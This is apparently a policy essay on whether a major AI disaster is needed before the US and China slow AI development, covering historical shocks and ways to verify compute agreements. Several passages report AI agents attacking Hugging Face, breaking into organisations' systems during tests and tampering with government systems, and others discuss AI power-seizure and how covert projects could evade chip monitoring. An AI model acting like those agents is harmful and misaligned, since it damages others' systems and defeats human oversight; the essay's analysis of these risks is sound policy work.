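By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the measures described so far, and the United States and China had not agreed to any limits on research. Many people who favour restraint doubt that this will change until AI has visibly hurt a great many people. They may want an early agreement like the one Plan A calls for, but they don't expect to get one.

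### The company head and the "best case"

The best-known statement of this view comes second-hand from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. He says he heard it in private from the head of a leading AI company, whom he won't name. He has told the story several times, and the wording varies.

In a December 2025 episode of The Diary Of CEO, *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, Russell said the executive foresees either a Chernobyl-scale disaster that forces governments to regulate or a much worse loss of control. He gave a weaker version in an interview the same month, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, in which the executive doesn't expect effective regulation without a disaster on that scale. Russell's wording was strongest in February 2026, when he said in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster"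 Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* that the scenarios were so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster". He repeated the "best case" part to Gilman a few months later, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*.

The executive makes the same prediction in every version and never hopes for a disaster. He compares two futures in which governments have failed to act early, and prefers the one the world can recover from. But the story rests on one witness's memory of one unnamed person, which is too little to support Gilman's conclusion that the industry's leaders as a whole have accepted that a disaster is needed. The executive's pessimism also serves his interests, since a company head who is sure that no government will act has a reason to keep building.

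Russell himself is more sympathetic. In The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he says he believes the heads of the main companies all want to disarm, but that investors would fire any who did so alone.

"Chernobyl-scale" covers a wide range of disasters. Russell told Gilman that it might mean a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid or freezes a country's banks for weeks, or an engineered pathogen. He estimated that Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost a trillion dollars, and that Covid-19 killed 20 million, about 5,000 times as many, and cost 16 trillion dollars.

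Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, expects something near the lower end of that range. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his prediction from early November that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". He means an AI-powered attack that causes a huge power failure. He thinks the world could recover from it and that it might make leaders other than Trump take notice.

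### Why governments might wait for visible harm

When a government slows AI down, it immediately loses economic growth and angers companies. If the policy works, no disaster happens, and voters can't tell whether the government prevented one or none was coming. If a disaster does happen, people blame the same government for having done too little. It is especially easy to put off dealing with the danger from superintelligence because nobody has seen it, and experts disagree about whether it exists. The companies can't slow down on their own, for the reason Russell gives. A president who believes that the winner of the race wins everything probably won't change his mind because of another report.

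A crisis also changes which policies are possible. *Introducing Plan A* cites the economist Milton Friedman's claim that real political change happens only in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready will shape the future. The political scientist John Kingdon similarly argued that a policy passes when people can no longer deny a problem, experts have a workable solution and the politics are favourable at the same time. Such moments are rare and short, so anyone who wants to use one needs to have a finished proposal beforehand.

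American drug law is a good example. Senators introduced a bill to strengthen it in 1933, but the bill stalled for years. In 1937 a company sold an untested medicine that killed about a hundred people, many of them children. Congress passed the law in 1938, and since then manufacturers have had to show that new drugs are safe before selling them. Russell told Gilman that the White House had begun talking to AI companies about a regime like the one that grew out of this law.

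The view has exceptions. Countries agreed on the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty before any disaster in either place. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York passed laws on frontier AI in 2025. These AI laws mostly require companies to assess risks, publish safety plans and report incidents. None directly slows AI development, so a defender of the view can still argue that governments will adopt more burdensome rules only after a disaster.

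### Four conditions

A disaster can produce a slowdown only if the world survives it with working governments and people see plainly that AI caused it. Those governments then have to treat it as a reason for restraint rather than a reason to arm, and act before the next disaster, which may be larger.

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, examined when past shocks led to international agreements and gives a similar list. Its five conditions are clear attribution, harm that crosses borders, aligned political incentives, an institution that can convene states and draft a treaty, and a solution ready to adopt. The institution and the ready solution largely determine how quickly governments can act. Cross-border harm matters because a country that suffers alone can change its own rules, whereas a coordinated slowdown has to bind several states.

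A disaster is survivable by definition, so whether a slowdown follows depends on attribution, restraint and speed. In the first section's table of invented numbers, a slowdown followed 25 of every 45 disasters, or 56%. For that to happen, each of the three conditions would have to hold about 82% of the time, given that the earlier ones held. If each holds only 60% of the time, a slowdown follows just 22% of disasters, and the chance of catastrophe after a disaster rises from 19% to about 26%. Someone can therefore think each condition is fairly likely to hold and still expect no slowdown after most disasters.

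### What earlier shocks produced

| Shock | Binding agreement | Time taken | Did it limit the dangerous activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, August 1945 | None; the Baruch Plan failed | – | No |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline, June 1963; test ban, August 1963 | 8 and 9 months | Partly |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | About 2 years | Yes |
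| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two conventions, September 1986 | 5 months | No |
| Covid-19, from early 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | About 5 years | No |

The atomic bombs killed more than 100,000 people, and the cause was clear. Within a year, in June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards, and punish violators. No country could veto the punishments. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never put into effect.

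Restraint was the condition that failed, since Stalin had responded to Hiroshima by speeding up the Soviet bomb project, which succeeded in August 1949. Baruch had in effect asked the Soviet Union to accept inspections while the United States kept its monopoly until the last stage of his plan. Anyone who proposes an AI agreement that preserves the American lead is asking something similar of China.

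The missile crisis killed hardly anyone, but it convinced both superpowers that they might destroy each other by accident. Attribution was not a problem, and much of the solution already existed. Diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958 but disagreed over how many inspections were needed to detect underground explosions. The 1963 treaty avoided that dispute by allowing underground tests and banning all others. Restraint was only partial, because the Soviet Union also concluded that it needed more missiles, and its stockpile grew from roughly 3,000 warheads to about 40,000 by 1986. The Option Space argues that later agreements still built on the hotline and the test ban, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first limits on strategic arms in 1972. A first agreement that limits very little can therefore still be useful if there is time for a second.

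Chernobyl met all four conditions, at least for a modest treaty. Radioactive fallout crossed borders, and technicians at a Swedish power station detected it two days after the explosion, so Moscow couldn't hide the accident for long. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed and had the experts and lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member. Five months after the explosion, states adopted two conventions, one requiring them to warn one another of nuclear accidents and the other setting up a system for requesting help. But neither convention restricted nuclear power, and the last reactor at Chernobyl ran until 2000. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same maximum severity rating but led only to a non-binding action plan.

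The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 helped restrain nuclear power in the United States, though it caused no immediate deaths and released little radiation. It led to no treaty, because the harm stayed inside the country, but American regulators approved no new commercial reactors until 2012. Fear of accidents wasn't the only reason, since orders for reactors were already falling before the meltdown.

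Covid-19 killed far more people than any of the others, and the world survived it. Governments still argue about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, so the disaster has no agreed cause. Agreement on a response was also slow. The World Health Organization's members agreed to negotiate a treaty only in December 2021 and took more than three years to finish it. The treaty has no direct enforcement, and the United States is not part of it. The WHO already existed, but that wasn't enough to overcome the quarrel between the United States and China.

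The ozone agreement went furthest. In 1974, two chemists warned that common industrial gases would destroy the ozone layer, and the industry fought regulation for a decade. When scientists discovered the hole over Antarctica, a UN agency had already done preparatory work for a treaty, and the manufacturer DuPont had profitable substitutes. Countries have since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

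In these cases, more deaths did not reliably lead to more restraint. Only the missile crisis and the ozone hole led to international limits on the dangerous activity itself, and both were frightening discoveries with few immediate victims. These are only a handful of famous cases, and The Option Space calls its own findings a rough map. Still, the cases support a weaker version of the executive's claim, in which governments often need a fright before they act together, but not necessarily a disaster.

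### What small harms produced in 2026

Governments had several AI scares in 2026, which partly test this view. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, which had shown alarming cyberattack abilities in testing. The Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend them three days later, according to Gilman. The government had therefore imposed a compulsory restriction on frontier AI before the models had harmed anyone, but the suspension lasted only a couple of weeks, and Fable 5 was on general sale again by July.

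OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack easily met the first two conditions, since the damage was small and OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. Later, at the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, starting in April, during badly configured tests. Landymore writes that rogue agents also attacked or tampered with government systems.

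Some companies temporarily paused parts of their work. Two representatives responded to the July attack by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems and fine a company that defied an emergency order $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It probably wouldn't cover the July attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model. In late November the bill was still in committee.

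Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of these eleven other bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The White House preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess the safety of the companies' AI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord did not rule out future regulation, but that Trump encouraged the industry to police itself. The White House's Super Intelligence Force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire their external auditors. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating the leading AI companies. The investigation had reportedly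 started before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, so it probably wasn't a response to the disclosure.

By early December, the incidents had led to no binding federal law and no international limit. State laws bound the companies, and more states were passing them, but the main state laws on frontier AI came before the attack.

The executive would have predicted this, but it is weak evidence for his view. Suppose he would have given a 95% chance that Congress passes no binding law within five months of a small incident. Someone who thinks Congress will act without a disaster, but slowly, might put the chance at 85%. Because the two predictions are so close, the outcome hardly favours either view.

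The next Congress will be a better test. Voters gave Democrats both chambers in November, and more than half of those in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In a September poll cited by the Associated Press, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would also let a federal agency limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow.

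If Congress passed such a law in 2027 without a disaster, the executive would be wrong, at least about national rules. Passing one will be difficult because Trump could veto it, and an override needs two-thirds of each chamber. The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so if every member voted, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Only one Republican had backed the SAFE AI Act by early December. Most of the Act's provisions would take effect 18 months after passage, so if it passed in June 2027, it would not fully apply until December 2028, although the government could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

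A different scandal shows how quickly Washington can move. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive close to Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Her former company already faced allegations of helping to get restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department closed a loophole in the chip rules on 16 November and blacklisted the company a week later. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The case fits Friedman's advice about having a plan ready, since the department already had the legal powers it needed and Congress had several bills drafted. But Washington was alarmed by the prospect of China getting better AI, and the measures it chose help America stay ahead without slowing American companies down.

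### Why waiting is a bad strategy

Even if the executive is right that governments won't act before a disaster, it doesn't follow that anyone should wait for one. A disaster would kill people, and it might still not produce the slowdown.

The first disaster may be too large to recover from. An AI system's attempt to seize power would prompt restraint only if the system were capable enough to frighten governments but too weak to succeed. A failed attempt is reasonably likely to come first if AI takes two years to pass through that range, but there may be none if recursive self-improvement takes it through in two months. Engineered pathogens pose a similar problem, because nobody releasing one can ensure that it kills thousands and not millions. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, the world has avoided nuclear disaster since 1945 partly through luck, and people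 can't count on the same luck with a technology beyond their control.

Investigators could find it even harder to establish the cause of an AI disaster than the origin of Covid-19. If an AI system crashes a financial market, they may have to work out whether the model misbehaved, its owner deployed it badly or a criminal directed it. Each cause would need a different remedy, and a company facing lawsuits will favour an explanation that makes somebody else responsible. A government might also mistake an accident involving a rival's AI for a deliberate attack and retaliate, starting a war.

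Even a correct explanation of a disaster can lead to more racing. If criminals used a Chinese model to black out American cities, many people in Washington would call for better American AI to defend against it. Hiroshima led Moscow to race harder, and the Nvidia scandal pushed Washington toward racing too.

*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it a fantasy that a big enough shock would bring the world to its senses. It predicts a minimal response, or one that backfires badly. Chernobyl and the ozone treaty show that this is too pessimistic as a general rule. But the ozone treaty worked because people had spent years preparing for it, and people who merely wait for a disaster won't have done that preparation.

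### Preparing before the crisis

Preparation helps whether an agreement comes before or after a disaster. A tested way to inspect data centres makes an early agreement easier to sign. If governments don't sign one before a disaster, the same method lets them act within months afterwards instead of years.

With the invented numbers from the first section, moving ten percentage points of probability from "disaster, then no slowdown" to "disaster, then slowdown" lowers the total risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. So preparation is valuable even to someone who thinks an early agreement is impossible. It is more valuable still if it sometimes brings about an early agreement where there would otherwise have been no slowdown, before or after a disaster.

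Some of this work has to start before a disaster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately if governments let them in, but that the vast majority of the methods it studied need years of research first. Building institutions also takes time. The IAEA's existing staff helped states finish the Chernobyl conventions in five months, while the treaty banning landmines took 14 months on a deliberately fast track and the Law of the Sea took nine years. AI has no body like the IAEA. The incident channel that the US and China set up in September could help them establish what happened after an accident, and a new House caucus plans to investigate AI failures quickly and brief Congress, but neither can draft a treaty and bring the world's governments together to sign it.

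Preparing a plan for a slowdown is not enough, because a crisis favours any plan that is ready, including one for a national project to build superintelligence first. Supporters of a slowdown therefore also need allies in government, in both Beijing and Washington. Plans also go out of date, as the draft treaty's light rules for existing models seem to have done within about a year. Somebody would have to revise an emergency plan for nearly every new generation of models, perhaps for years without an emergency.

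## Whether an agreement could be verified, and how long it would hold

Washington and Beijing will each want to know that the other is keeping an agreement, whether they sign it before or after a disaster. Training a frontier model today takes many chips, which inspectors can count, unlike ideas. Most verification proposals therefore involve first locating the chips and then determining what they are being used for.

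### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to control. Few companies design AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced ones. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of these advanced chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Governments could order the factories to sell only to licensed customers, and could station inspectors there to record every chip. Inspectors could also track the highly specialised machines that a secret factory would need. Scher and Thiergart think these measures would probably prevent covert production for years, unless very capable AI found another way to make chips.

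Existing chips are harder to locate, because there are millions of them and nobody has kept a central record. Most are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and governments could trace many of the rest through sales records from Nvidia, TSMC and others. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips this way. In its scenario, each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

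Smuggling is a good test of this estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of all the compute in China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that China had kept finding ways to acquire restricted chips. The chipmaker's sales records identify only the first buyer of a smuggled chip.

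Plan A assumes that China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, out of some 200 million worldwide. Smugglers may have delivered enough chips by 2025 to supply all of that hidden computing power. Those chips would be old by 2029, and inspectors would presumably find many of them in large commercial clusters. But 98.5% looks optimistic unless investigators start tracing smuggled chips well before the census.

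Once the governments have located the chips, they move nearly all of them to declared data centres. Inspectors count a random sample of the chips on each visit, while cameras and guarded perimeters prevent anyone from removing chips between visits. Small sites also matter, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many places. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run.

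### Finding out what the chips do

A declared chip could still be training a forbidden model. Inspectors can't simply read everything on the machines, since they would learn trade secrets and perhaps military ones. Several recent designs get around this with network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. They work roughly as follows:

1. A tap records all traffic between the data centre and the outside world. The gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) turns this traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that would no longer match if anyone altered the data, and stamps each with the time.
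2. The operator keeps the full records, and the inspectors keep only the fingerprints.
3. Later the inspectors pick some records at random. The operator has to enter them into a sealed computer, which checks them against the fingerprints and repeats the declared work to see whether it produces the same traffic.
4. The sealed computer gives the inspectors an answer in a form both sides agreed beforehand, and nothing else.

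*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the two governments don't first need a computer they both trust, because they can repeat the same calculation on different machines and compare the results while people guard the equipment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds memory wiping, so that nothing undeclared can stay on the chips.

Random checks can detect cheating even when few records are false. If 1% of the records conceal forbidden work and inspectors check 300 records at random, the chance that they miss all the false ones is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This assumes that checking a false record always exposes it and that the taps capture everything. A training run that stayed inside one building might send almost nothing through the gateway, so inspectors would also have to add up the chip time that the declared work used and show that too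 little remained for a forbidden run.

Network taps are cheap at the boundary of a data centre and more expensive inside it, where far more data moves. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates the upfront cost at under 0.01% of the data centre's cost for boundary taps and about 0.2–1.5% for internal taps. For data centres worth a trillion dollars, that is less than $100 million at the boundary and $2–15 billion inside. Tapping only a sample of the internal cables might therefore cost a few billion dollars, which is little compared with what it would protect.

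A cruder method needs no access to anyone's code. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the enormous updates that chips exchange during a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. But the method wouldn't stop existing models from doing AI research.

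They also discuss chips that report their own location. A chip sends signals to servers around the world, and the response times show roughly where it is. Each chip identifies itself with a secret key, so a government that extracted the key could make a missing chip seem to be where it belonged. A faster option is to put a small secure processor beside each existing chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anybody tampers with it. They estimate these preparation times:

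| Method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in declared data centres | None, once governments allow access |
| Register of chips, owners and locations | Under a year |
| Secure processor fitted beside existing chips | One to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and install |
| New chips that securely report their location | At least two years, then over a year to replace most existing chips |

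The Plan A team expects its monitoring devices to take one or two years. Cankaya agrees that the basic hardware for taps is already on sale, but security and integration still need work. The devices would have to withstand attacks by states willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. Engineers also need to know which rules they are checking. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, which builds such tools, asks governments and AI companies for guidance because some tools can check only one claim, such as that a data centre is running an approved model.

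An agreement signed tomorrow would at first have to rely on people to verify compliance. This is feasible but intrusive, and it works much better for simple rules, such as a temporary stop to all training, than for a limit that rises in steps.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to verify some agreements, but severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons. Armies would not want a rival's inspectors to take their drones apart. Verification could succeed for data centres while much of military AI remained unverified.

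### Looking for what nobody declared

Whistleblowers and interviews can uncover things no device would record, such as an order to falsify the register. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective and note strong precedents for them. A covert project needs skilled researchers, and any of them might report it, although doing so is much more dangerous in some countries than in others.

Intelligence agencies can search for secret data centres by recruiting sources, hacking networks and looking for unexplained electricity use, but AI chips look like other computers from a distance. Scher and Thiergart think the search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered, but they wouldn't make it the main safeguard. The Plan A team's worst case is a Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric dam, with its own source of power.

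The team calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, mainly because it would have so little compute. In 2029, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, and a project with 500,000 would have one two-hundredth of that. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a common assumption, the project would need about 14 years to do the research that the whole industry could do in one year at full speed.

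The conclusion is plausible but weaker than it sounds. The team's members disagreed about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they remain uncertain. If inspectors had missed ten times as many chips, the same calculation would give about four and a half years instead of a decade. The estimate also depends on what a covert project could learn from everyone else's research.

### When detection comes too late

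Even a perfect inspector is useless if the report arrives after the cheater has won. An agreement protects its members only if

time to detect + time to respond < time the cheater needs for a decisive lead.

If detecting a banned project takes a year and responding takes four months, a project that needs ten years is no great threat, but one that needs nine months could finish before anyone detected it. American officials assessed the START nuclear treaty similarly, asking both whether they would notice cheating and whether they could take countermeasures in time.

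In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how this condition changes during a pause. He imagines a leader and a follower six months behind it. When AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers, both stop improving their models for 36 months but continue safety research. In this scenario, compute keeps doubling every six months, and quadrupling the compute used for research doubles its speed, so research using a fixed share of compute doubles in speed each year.

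The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying is fast while the gap is wide and slows as it closes. If copying closes a share δ of the gap each month, and *u* is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops, the follower catches up in about

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ months.

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that a follower six months behind would need about a year to catch a leader that had stopped. For the follower to catch up in that time, copying must supply 81% of its initial progress and close 10.6% of the gap each month. A leader can therefore stop for longer than its nominal lead before being caught. If it only slows down, it still eventually loses its lead unless it progresses at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone.

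When both countries have stopped, the danger is that one will secretly cheat. Gan shows that monitoring can support an agreement under two conditions. A country that discovers cheating must prefer restarting its own programme to keeping it stopped, and the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating must not exceed what each country gains from the agreement.

### One case with its numbers

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats while the other keeps pausing, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it resumes development and both race, getting 1.0 each.

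If a cheater has a chance *q* of being found out in time, cheating has an expected payoff of 3.2 − 2.2*q*. This is less than the 2.5 from complying when *q* is above 32%.

If monitoring uncovers cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of a discovery within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *mw* is 0.383. At the start of the pause the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so *m* must be 0.032 for the chance of discovery in that time to reach 32%. The average wait for a discovery would then be 31 months, but a cheater couldn't count on going undetected that long.

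Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, where *m* is the amount of monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.056. At that maximum, the follower's catch-up time must be at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
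|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

During these two years, both countries' models and the gap between them stay the same, so outsiders would see no change. But the follower's chips multiply, so the later a secret programme starts, the faster it catches up. After month 18.9, catching up would take less than 6.9 months, and both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

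Other assumptions move the date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

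Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both. In the last row, a stronger China makes agreement harder. A follower six months behind but with equal compute catches up in 4.4 months from the start, and the agreement doesn't begin, although it would if monitoring cost half as much.

### What the clock implies for five years

Plan A's pause lasts five years, from 2035 to 2040. Gan does not give a definite verdict on whether the agreement would fail before the pause ends, but says this depends on the cost of monitoring, the speed of the response and the verified safety commitments. Running his equations forward gives a rough idea of what would be needed. The follower's catch-up time falls to about 3.5 months after three years, 2 months after four, and close to one month near the end. If monitoring cost half of Gan's figure, the agreement would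 hold until about month 37. Adding equal safety research would extend that to about month 42. Cheaper monitoring alone would sustain the agreement for all five years only if its cost fell to about a sixth of Gan's figure and the response were immediate.

On these numbers, a five-year pause would probably fail, but the numbers are illustrative, and Gan says there is no evidence for setting some of the payoffs. He also treats being overtaken as decisive in itself. But in his simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

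The most important assumption is that the cheater secretly uses its whole national programme, including all the new chips, which Plan A tries to prevent. If Plan A's devices work, the cheater has only the 1.5% of chips that inspectors never found, and that stock can't grow as long as the control of new chips holds. With 1.5% of the follower's initial compute and no growth, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about 33 months, whether the cheating starts in the first year or the fifth, and by then the project would only have matched everyone else's old models.

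This largely reconciles Gan's estimate of months with the Plan A team's estimate of a decade. The time an agreement can hold runs down only while a country can secretly use its declared chips. Counting chips is therefore not enough for a long pause, and the devices that check what the chips do must work before the catch-up time gets short. A government could still expel the inspectors and use its data centres openly, but other countries would know immediately, and the outcome would depend only on how they responded.

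Gan also finds that monitoring that only just deters cheating would leave an attempt with a 68% chance of success. Someone who thinks a single secret project could end in catastrophe would want that chance to be much lower. Reducing it to 10% at the start of the pause would take an *m* of 0.19, at a cost of 5.2, which is more than three times what each country gains from the agreement.

The threat to restart may also fail to deter cheating. If a race would very probably end in catastrophe, a government that discovered cheating might prefer not to restart, and the cheater could rely on that. With the AI Futures Project's much higher risk estimates, Gan finds that the agreement can hold only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race more survivable, until month 10.4. Fear of losing control can still make an agreement easier to keep, as argued earlier, because a government that was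 frightened enough of its own AI would not expect to gain from cheating, as the cheater in Gan's analysis still does.

### If the agreement breaks with ten or a hundred times the compute

Kokotajlo estimates that a failed deal could restart the race with ten to a hundred times as much compute. If compute doubles every six months, it would grow that much in 20 to 40 months. In Gan's model, the stretch of development that takes 18 months at full speed before the pause would take about eight months with ten times the compute and about three with a hundred times. Researchers would have much less time to solve any alignment problems that remained after the pause.

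The most direct remedy is to limit how many chips the factories make, but this makes a hidden stock more valuable. Plan A instead lets the number of chips grow and relies on what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country puts its new data centres where the other could seize them, and destroys them if the deal collapses.

The incentive is sound, since an owner about to lose a data centre would rather wreck it than hand it over. But the owner may think it can defend the site, or may remove the best chips first. Both sides also have to act quickly, because a country that destroys its data centres while its rival hesitates loses the race. That pressure could make a crisis more dangerous and raise the risk of war. Even if both sides fully keep their promises, they still have the compute they had when they signed and everything they have learned since.

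Another remedy is to let the stock of chips grow only in a form that is hard to misuse. Scher and Thiergart suggest developing chips that can run models but not train them. Customers would get more AI while training capacity stayed about the same. This would work much better if running models still contributed little to AI research, but that is no longer true at the leading companies.

A limit that rises in steps also reduces the overhang, because some of the new compute goes into supervised progress instead of piling up. A fixed restart date leaves little to gain from starting to cheat near the end of a pause, because the cheater wouldn't have time to catch up before everyone restarts. However, companies could prepare to race as soon as the date arrived.

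### Efficient new algorithms

The hardest case is an algorithm so efficient that a hidden stock of chips is enough to develop advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a covert project with one two-hundredth of the world's research compute could do in less than five years what all of that compute could do at the start, because 3⁵ is 243. If algorithms improved at half that rate, it would need almost ten years. The Plan A team's estimate of more than a decade therefore depends heavily on slowing algorithmic progress or keeping new algorithms from the covert project, but the plan calls for publishing nearly all research.

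The team's answer is for regulators to steer companies towards improvements that are hard for others to copy. Anyone can copy a new model design or a better way to train from a published paper. It is harder to pass on huge collections of practice tasks, software built around particular hardware, or methods that only work with enormous amounts of compute. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement estimates that 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale. If so, a covert project couldn't use most of what it read. But the other 10% might include the discovery that matters, and inspectors can't measure how efficient an idea will be before someone has had it.

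Another reader wants to treat AI research as the United States has treated sensitive radar technology since the Second World War. Only researchers with security clearance would see advanced work, and publishing it would be a crime. Chinese officials would be stationed in American laboratories, and American officials in Chinese ones. The obvious benefit is that terrorists and small companies would learn less.

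Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem between the two governments. As a third participant replied, both would know about any breakthrough and be better placed than anyone else to run the algorithm in secret. The agreement would survive only if each government feared the result enough to refuse to run the algorithm even when it expected the other to run it. The critic more or less conceded this, and gave humanity a 5% chance of lasting three years after such a discovery even if only the two governments had it. He still wants secrecy because it would delay the discovery.

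Kokotajlo objects that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI is safe, though he would consider it if governments were willing and could limit the harm. Neither proposal provides a way to verify that nobody has had a dangerous idea. Openness gives outsiders a better chance of recognising such an idea, while secrecy may delay it for longer. In both cases, the agreement has to achieve its purpose before someone has the idea.

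### How long arms agreements have lasted

Agreements also end for reasons unrelated to inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, a 15-year treaty, in 1991. It outlasted the Soviet Union, and New START replaced it in 2010 with a ten-year term and an optional five-year extension. The two sides agreed on that extension in January 2021, days before the treaty would have expired. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal after about two years.

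Plan A needs an agreement that lasts eleven years, from 2029 to 2040. One that lasted as long as START would be enough, and one that lasted as long as New START did before its suspension would barely be enough. One that ended as quickly as the Iran deal would collapse in 2031, soon after research had restarted. If the risk of collapse is about 6% a year, an agreement has an even chance of lasting eleven years. At 10% a year, the chance is 31%.

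Three treaties are far too few to estimate the true rate. START and New START also had an advantage that an AI agreement would lack, since nuclear arsenals left alone don't become many times more powerful within a couple of years. But two governments that thought AI might kill everyone would have a stronger reason to renew their agreement than either had to keep the Iran deal.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a better fit in one respect, because it limited a technology that both superpowers might have developed further. It had no end date and lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew. President George W. Bush said it hindered defence against terrorists and rogue states, a new threat from outside the treaty. An AI agreement could end the same way if a country that hadn't signed began to catch up.

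### How restraint should end

Letting members leave an agreement makes it easier to sign but harder to rely on. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance in earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found that none specifies the conditions under which its restrictions would be unnecessary. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

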